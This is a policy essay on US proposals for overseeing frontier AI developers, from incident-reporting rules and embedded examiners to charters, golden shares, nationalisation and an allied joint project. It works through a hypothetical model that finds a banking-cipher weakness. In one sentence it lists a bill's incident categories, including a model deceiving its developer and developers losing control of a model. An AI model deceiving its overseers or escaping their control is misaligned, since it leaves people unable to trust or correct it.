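Embedded examiners have a long history in dangerous industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s. They walk round the plant, read its logs and talk to its operators. An inspector who is there every day can notice things that no form covers, which is useful when officials don't know what a company has discovered. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators but could still send them away, which they could not do with the examiners proposed in the SAFE draft.

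CAISI would have to grow a great deal to do this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes it as small but talented, with no power to make anyone listen. Its British counterpart has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. Hashim and colleagues mainly object to the timetable, under which the secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months.

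Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that goes further than licensing. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress has created an agency to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### A weakness in encryption

Suppose that on 10 March a developer is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a mathematical weakness in a cipher that protects payments between banks. Exploiting the weakness would take a very large data centre. The model did what the engineers asked, nobody has been harmed, and nobody outside the company knows about the finding.

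| Instrument | Who must hear about the weakness |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody, though an auditor might come across it |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody at once, but a large developer's next quarterly summary of risks might mention it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody within the 72 hours, because no incident has occurred |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody, because the model is unreleased and the discovery came in a test |
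| EU AI Act | Probably nobody until the developer puts the model on the European market |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Nobody at once, but the Commerce Department might learn of the risk within three months |
| MONITOR Act | Probably nobody until the developer seeks approval to release the model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators would probably see it while testing the model |

Under all of these rules except the SAFE draft, officials would probably not learn of the weakness for weeks or months. None of the rules clearly requires the developer to warn the banks.

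The FRONTIER Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident: somebody accesses a model's weights without permission, a catastrophic risk causes harm, the developer loses control of the model, or the model deceives the developer in a way that greatly increases the danger. Discovering a dangerous capability during a well-run test is not an incident under this definition. If a thief later copied the engineers' notes on the cipher but left the weights alone, that would not be an incident either, at least until somebody used the notes to cause a disaster.

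Large developers would also have to send the department a summary, about every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. The company would have to include the weakness only if it concluded that the weakness created a material risk of a disaster on the scale the bill describes. It might reasonably decide that an attack needing a huge data centre did not. Even if it reported the risk, it would only have to summarise it, without naming the cipher. It could also ignore the risk that the NSA would exploit the weakness, since the bill excludes risks from the government's lawful activities.

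The secretary could use an emergency order to have the model switched off, but the cipher would be just as weak and the engineers would still know how to attack it.

Congress seems to have left discoveries out because Trahan and Obernolte, like the drafters of the state laws, treated the model as the danger, even though what a model finds can outlast it. Lack of interest does not seem to be the reason. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that Mythos's hacking abilities moved her to support the FRONTIER Act's forerunner.

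A framework that Senator Maria Cantwell published in October comes closer to covering discoveries. It would require developers to disclose material safety and security risks and report incidents involving dangerous cyber capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. A weakness in the encryption of bank payments sounds like a material risk, but a company's lawyers would read that phrase narrowly unless Congress mentioned discoveries in other people's software. The framework is also not a bill. Representative Deborah Ross has a bill on reporting flaws in AI, but the reporting would be voluntary.

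### An equities process for companies

The federal equities process applies to discoveries whether or not there has been an accident. But it binds only the government, and none of the provisions above would extend it to companies.

Congress could make developers submit every serious discovery to the interagency board. The board might warn people the company would not have told, but it could also order that the discovery be kept secret. The public might be worse off than under coordinated disclosure whenever an intelligence agency wanted a flaw for its own use, and the result would be uncomfortably close to China's rule.

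A safer version would borrow the deadlines and the written record but leave out the option of keeping a flaw for espionage. The developer would have to warn the maker within a fixed time unless a civilian office allowed a delay. This would work for most software flaws, but less well for the banks' cipher, which has no single maker. Standards bodies, browser companies and thousands of banks would have to act, and a warning to all of them would soon be public. Somebody must decide who hears first, and a board that included representatives of banks and hospitals would have a better claim to decide than a company or the NSA alone.

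American cryptographers once tried a somewhat similar process. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, wanted to patent, then withdrew the order after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their cryptography papers before publishing them. Davida, a panel member, dissented. The arrangement let the agency ask researchers not to publish, but did nothing for people who were relying on a weak cipher. Any new process would need to represent people in that position from the start.

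### Captured inspectors and leaked reports

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors anticipated that auditors might go easy on the developers who pay them. Neither a developer nor its annual auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. These precautions are sensible, but an assessor would still have an incentive to keep its clients happy because it would have only five possible clients.

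Government inspectors would not depend on fees from the companies they inspect, but they would still face pressure. Transformer's article on CAISI describes the June decision to block Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle between officials, advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president. CAISI's tests apparently had little effect on the decision. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected in May that a review that intelligence officials ran and the companies helped to design would not be independent either. She noted that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them.

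The nuclear regulator limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, so that inspectors do not grow too close to the people they watch. CAISI could also rotate its evaluators between developers. Politicians' influence is harder to limit, but requiring officials to state their reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing would make it more visible.

Anthropic has been showing lawmakers a draft bill under which only a federal court in Washington could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. After the June shutdown, the company has an obvious reason to want this. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the secretary act first and defend the order afterwards.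 This is better if a danger really is imminent, but it also lets an official halt a model by merely claiming that one is.

Critics also fear leaks, because an office that collected reports of unpatched weaknesses would be an excellent target for foreign spies. In January 2024 attackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weak points. The agency found no sign that the attackers had taken the files but warned that they might have seen them. The FRONTIER Act would spread sensitive reports more widely, because any state attorney general could request companies' incident reports and quarterly summaries.

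A law can reduce this risk by collecting less information. For the banks' cipher, the developer could give officials an estimate of how urgently it needs replacing, but keep the method of attack in its own building for an embedded examiner to read. The July text already lets a company require its auditor to read files only on its premises, without copying them. However, the method may not be much safer there, given the doubts about developers' defences against foreign spies.

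### Delay and the advantage to incumbents

Licensing an AI model takes time, which also delays defenders' access to it. The newsletter Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes a hypothetical industry in which only three firms may carry out inspections and the wait for each appointment is nine months. American drug regulators aim to decide on urgent medicines in about six months and on others in about ten. A similar wait for an AI licence could leave hospitals without a model that finds their security flaws while criminals used a stolen or foreign one.

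Drug law also suggests a partial answer to the objection that licensing causes delay. Regulators can let seriously ill patients have a medicine before approving it, and a licensing law could similarly let vetted defenders use a model while officials were still testing it. The law could also give officials a deadline and require them to publish a reason if they missed it. Delay is a weaker objection to a duty to report discoveries, because a developer can send a report without waiting for permission.

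Larger companies can also afford more lawyers and auditors than new ones. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, warned at a December panel that inconsistent state rules would be particularly costly for small businesses. His warning supports a single national standard more than it supports having no standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the very largest developers would need a licensed assessor, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI supports parts of the Act to burden smaller rivals.

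The thresholds that protect small companies could also leave almost no duties on a start-up that cheaply copied a leading model's abilities, even though it might be just as dangerous. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If training a dangerous model became ten times cheaper, Congress would have to pass another law to cover the companies that could then afford it.

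## Public charters and public ownership

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, which would avoid the gap that thresholds leave. The charter would also change who sits on a company's board and what else the company may own. Others want the government to own some or all of the developers.

These proposals would change a developer's legal status or ownership as well as what it must report. They might make the developer accountable to the people it endangers. But they could also drive away the staff who make its discoveries, or leave nobody outside the government able to refuse the government's demands.

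| Proposal | Who would own the developer | Who could stop a release | Who else would see unpublished test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal charter | Private shareholders | Federal officials | Government testers and the new directors |
| Golden share | Private shareholders | Whoever holds the share | Nobody, unless the terms provide for it |
| Half ownership | A public fund and private shareholders | The board, on which the fund would have seats | The fund's directors |
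| Nationalisation | The government | The agency in charge | Inspectors and cleared members of Congress |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies | A body that the partners set up | The partner governments |

### Jayapal's charter

Jayapal released a framework for her National AI Charter Act on 1 October 2026 but has yet to introduce a bill. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Each company would need new approval every ten years.

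Each board would include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. Executives would sign safety and compliance statements every quarter, under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. Companies that refused or broke the terms would have to close, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026).

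Unlike most of the bills in Congress, the charter might cover a weakness that a developer found in the banks' encryption. It would give companies a legal duty to identify and prevent systemic risks and public harm, and such a weakness is surely a systemic risk. But this broad duty doesn't specify whom the company must warn or how soon.

The threat of perjury would probably help bad news reach senior executives. Since 2002, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and many now make their subordinates sign certificates too. Punishing a false certificate is harder, because prosecutors must prove that the executive knew it was false. The first chief executive to stand trial under the 2002 law, Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, was acquitted.

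Broadband Breakfast notes that Jayapal has not defined "AI company" or explained how her restrictions would apply to particular corporate structures. Without a definition, a hospital that writes its own software for reading X-rays might need a charter. Under her proposal, companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and chartered companies could not run search engines or social networks. Google does most of these things, so it would need to know which of its businesses to separate.

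In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal adds that companies could not deploy a model that might facilitate crime. Almost any useful model might facilitate crime, so this ban, read literally, would have stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing.

Jayapal's model is the national bank charter. A Treasury bureau gives the public thirty days to comment, then grants a charter to founders who show they have a sound plan, enough money and competent managers. The bank may then do little besides banking, a limit close to a public body's duty to act within its granted powers. Examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

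A bank's founders do not need a vote in Congress to get a national charter, and since 1927 these charters have had no expiry date. America's earlier experience with charters that Congress granted and had to renew was not encouraging. In 1816 Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States for twenty years. Senator Daniel Webster defended the bank in Congress and also worked for it as a lawyer, and he once complained to its president in a letter that it had not renewed his retainer. After President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter and withdrew the government's deposits, the bank called in loans, partly in the hope that the distress would make the government relent.

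A large developer would have the same reasons to court Congress as its ten-year charter neared its end. Congress would also find it hard to close a company whose models hospitals used every day. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* compares losing a charter to a corporate death penalty. That penalty may be too drastic to use against a company that hides a few flaws.

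One advantage of a vote in Congress is that a president cannot abuse it alone. A chartered developer would also remain private, so it could still turn down a Pentagon contract and sue if officials punished it. However, the new authority would decide on smaller developers, and they would have less protection.

Outside directors may achieve less than Jayapal hopes. Workers' representatives hold half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board, and the government of Lower Saxony has two more. The company still fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and American researchers exposed the cheating by testing cars on the road. A public-interest director at an AI developer could ask to see its list of unreported flaws, but would normally have to keep the list confidential, even from a hospital that those flaws put at risk.

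The ban on cross-ownership might have more effect. Amazon and Google would presumably have to choose between owning part of Anthropic and selling it computing power. That would remove one source of commercial pressure on the board, though it could make computing power more expensive.

### A veto without ownership

A golden share gives a government a veto over certain company decisions without making it the owner. The U.S. government obtained one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. The government received no ordinary equity but could block plant closures and other important decisions, as SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* explains. The terms gave these powers to Donald Trump by name while he was president.

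That September, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The administration used its veto to keep the plant open, according to Hindustan Times' *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman*, an editorial that opposes state shareholdings. The veto worked quickly and left the company's management in place. But the holder of a golden share need not give reasons or hear from anyone first unless the terms require it.

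In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports that some people want governments to hold golden shares in AI companies so that they could intervene when a company threatens public safety. A government could use such a share to stop a release, but it would do little when a developer keeps a flaw to itself, because there would be no proposal to block. The hospital would therefore gain nothing unless the terms of the share also required the company to disclose what it knew.

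A broad golden share would also give a president considerable power over a company that displeased him. A veto over Anthropic's stock market listing would have been a simpler threat than the procurement laws Pete Hegseth used against it. A safer version would allow a veto only over the release of dangerous models, on published grounds, and would be held by an office the president did not control.

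Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of government ownership distribute AI's profits and which strengthen oversight. OpenAI's reported offer of a 5 per cent stake, then worth about $43 billion, would mainly distribute profits, because so small a holding of ordinary shares rarely carries enough votes to decide anything. It could even weaken oversight, because a government that profits from a developer's models may be slower to find them dangerous. Trump wanted Intel's chief executive to resign until the government took a 10 per cent stake in the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

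### The case for public ownership

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. He also attacks Anthropic for wanting regulators to block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people. A threshold for emergency powers need not excuse smaller harms, so he is unfair to treat this one as permission to harm fifty. His comparison with weapons is harder to dismiss, because no democracy would let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, however careful its directors were.

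Public ownership would also solve problems that regulation leaves in place. A regulated developer still has shareholders who want it to hurry, and officials still depend on what it tells them. A government that owned the laboratory could read every test result and could afford to delay a profitable model.

An AI laboratory that became a federal agency would immediately owe public-law duties. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process would cover the flaws it found, and an inspector general could open its files. A volunteer maintainer, who could not make a private developer explain itself, could ask a court to review the agency's arbitrary refusal to explain itself, unless secrecy laws prevented this.

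In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that if the markets turn against the two companies, the research side of each should become something like a national laboratory overseen by Congress. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI laboratories, though on a much smaller scale.

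Waiting would save a lot of money. The Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading in November. That is more than a quarter of annual federal spending.

Security is another reason to plan for a developer's failure. If a developer went bankrupt, its models and its list of unpatched flaws would be assets, and creditors would want them sold to the highest bidder.

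Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in the summer of 2026, would give a public fund half the equity of every AI company with more than $200 million in annual AI revenue. Seven commissioners would vote the shares and place directors on the companies' boards. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate approval, and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. The commissioners would have to publish their votes every quarter.

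The fund's directors could put public safety ahead of profit even where company law or a company's charter said otherwise, which would remove the legal doubts that *eBay v. Newmark* raised. But they would also have to pursue worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, so they could defend almost any decision by pointing to one of these goals. Bebchuk and Tallarita warned of this problem with directors who answer to everybody.

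Sanders also wants the fund to contribute to direct payments to Americans, with up to 5 per cent of its value available each year. If the commissioners voted to delay a dangerous model, every voter could therefore lose money. The commissioners also could not use their votes in ways that coordinated competition between rival companies, which might stop them from slowing several developers at once.

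### Staff, secrecy and the power to refuse

Much of a developer's knowledge is held by employees who can leave. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers on a scale like the civil service's and let those who objected go elsewhere. This is more realistic if the whole market has collapsed, because rivals could not pay much either. If only one company failed, its best researchers would probably leave for a rival such as Google within weeks.

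They also want the most important public models to be open and transparent. Openness would suit a model that helps schools or doctors, but publishing a model like Mythos would give attackers a tool for finding flaws. The public laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous work secret, so voters would again depend on inspectors and committees.

Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that AI's purpose is to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing its owner does not change this. Public ownership does not guarantee disclosure of dangerous knowledge either. The NSA, a public agency, kept the flaw behind EternalBlue from Microsoft for five years.

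The greatest danger of nationalisation is that the government would no longer need a company's consent. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms at least started a public argument and two lawsuits. An official who made the same objection inside a state laboratory could be fired the same day. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and make censorship and surveillance easier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sacks Slams Sanders' AI Plan, Warns of 'CCP-Style Social Credit'*. Half ownership would be less dangerous because private shareholders could still object.

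### When the state owned nuclear knowledge

The United States has put a whole field of knowledge under state control before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it. The Act also made most nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private scientist working alone. Disclosing it to harm the country could carry the death penalty. Under a similar law for AI, the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic found would have been state secrets as soon as the companies found them.

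Congress created a joint committee to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase lawmakers later used for the intelligence agencies. This oversight did little for people who lived downwind of the nuclear tests in Nevada. Thousands of sheep died in Utah in the spring of 1953. The commission told the ranchers that fallout was not the cause, and they lost their lawsuit in 1956.

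Nearly 1,200 people later sued over cancers and other harm they blamed on the tests. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled against them because the government is immune from lawsuits over many of its policy choices. Congress apologised and offered compensation three years later. People harmed by a private company would not have faced that immunity.

Public ownership does not have to take away the right to sue. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company that Kim offers as a model for AI, was liable when more than a billion gallons of coal ash burst from one of its storage ponds in 2008. Congress had passed a law in the 1930s allowing people to sue it. A law that nationalised an AI developer would need a similar clause, or hospitals could lose a remedy they have now.

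The 1946 Act did not ruin nuclear research, partly because the commission left much of the work to outside employers. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford. A government could hire AI researchers through contractors in the same way, without being limited to civil-service pay.

Weapons advanced quickly under this system, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952. Civilian nuclear power developed more slowly. Companies could not own reactors, and most engineers could not see the data they needed to design one. By June 1954 a Soviet reactor was supplying electricity. That August, Congress let American companies own reactors under licence and gave them more access to the data, although the government continued to own the fuel for another ten years.

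In AI too, state control may speed up the work the state most wants. A nationalised developer could become very good at finding flaws for spies to use but remain slow to help volunteers fix them.

After 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it was too gentle with the industry, and Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. A government that owned an AI laboratory would need a separate inspector for the same reason.

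Nuclear secrecy was also easier to maintain because nobody can build a bomb without uranium or plutonium. Breaking a cipher takes only computers, and a mathematician may not need even those to discover how to do it.

### A partnership of allied governments

The largest AI models depend on advanced chips, which are scarce. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using this scarcity much as governments use the scarcity of nuclear material. Companies would need approval for the largest training runs, an international agency would check each country's rules, and countries that failed the check could not import the best chips.

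Belfield's fourth institution is a joint project between the United States, its allies and the companies. It would begin with a pilot and grow in stages, eventually absorbing the remaining projects. The largest models would then be developed at heavily guarded sites that several governments jointly controlled. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and AI researcher, had imagined a consortium directed by Washington, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*. Belfield would also give the allies a role.

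He argues that such a project would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a company or a single country. This is plausible, because an American president who wanted to use the models against his own citizens might need British or Japanese officials to cooperate, or at least not to intervene. More of the hospitals at risk would also be in countries with a say in the project, although a hospital in Brazil might not be.

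Competing companies now have models good enough to check each other's work, but once the project had absorbed its rivals, nobody outside it would have such a model.

Joint projects can also be slow. In 2006, seven partners agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. They hoped to start it in about 2016, but research is now scheduled to begin in 2034. Belfield expected rising costs to put frontier training beyond almost every company, which would have made a joint project more attractive to developers. But Anthropic's spending commitments suggest that the leading developers do not yet need government money, though they might still want government help protecting their models from foreign spies.

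The allies would also need a firm legal guarantee. In 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill secretly agreed to share work on the atomic bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. British scientists then helped build it at Los Alamos. Most members of Congress had never heard of the agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, which stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets with Britain. The British had built their own bomb by 1952, and Congress did not restore full cooperation until 1958.
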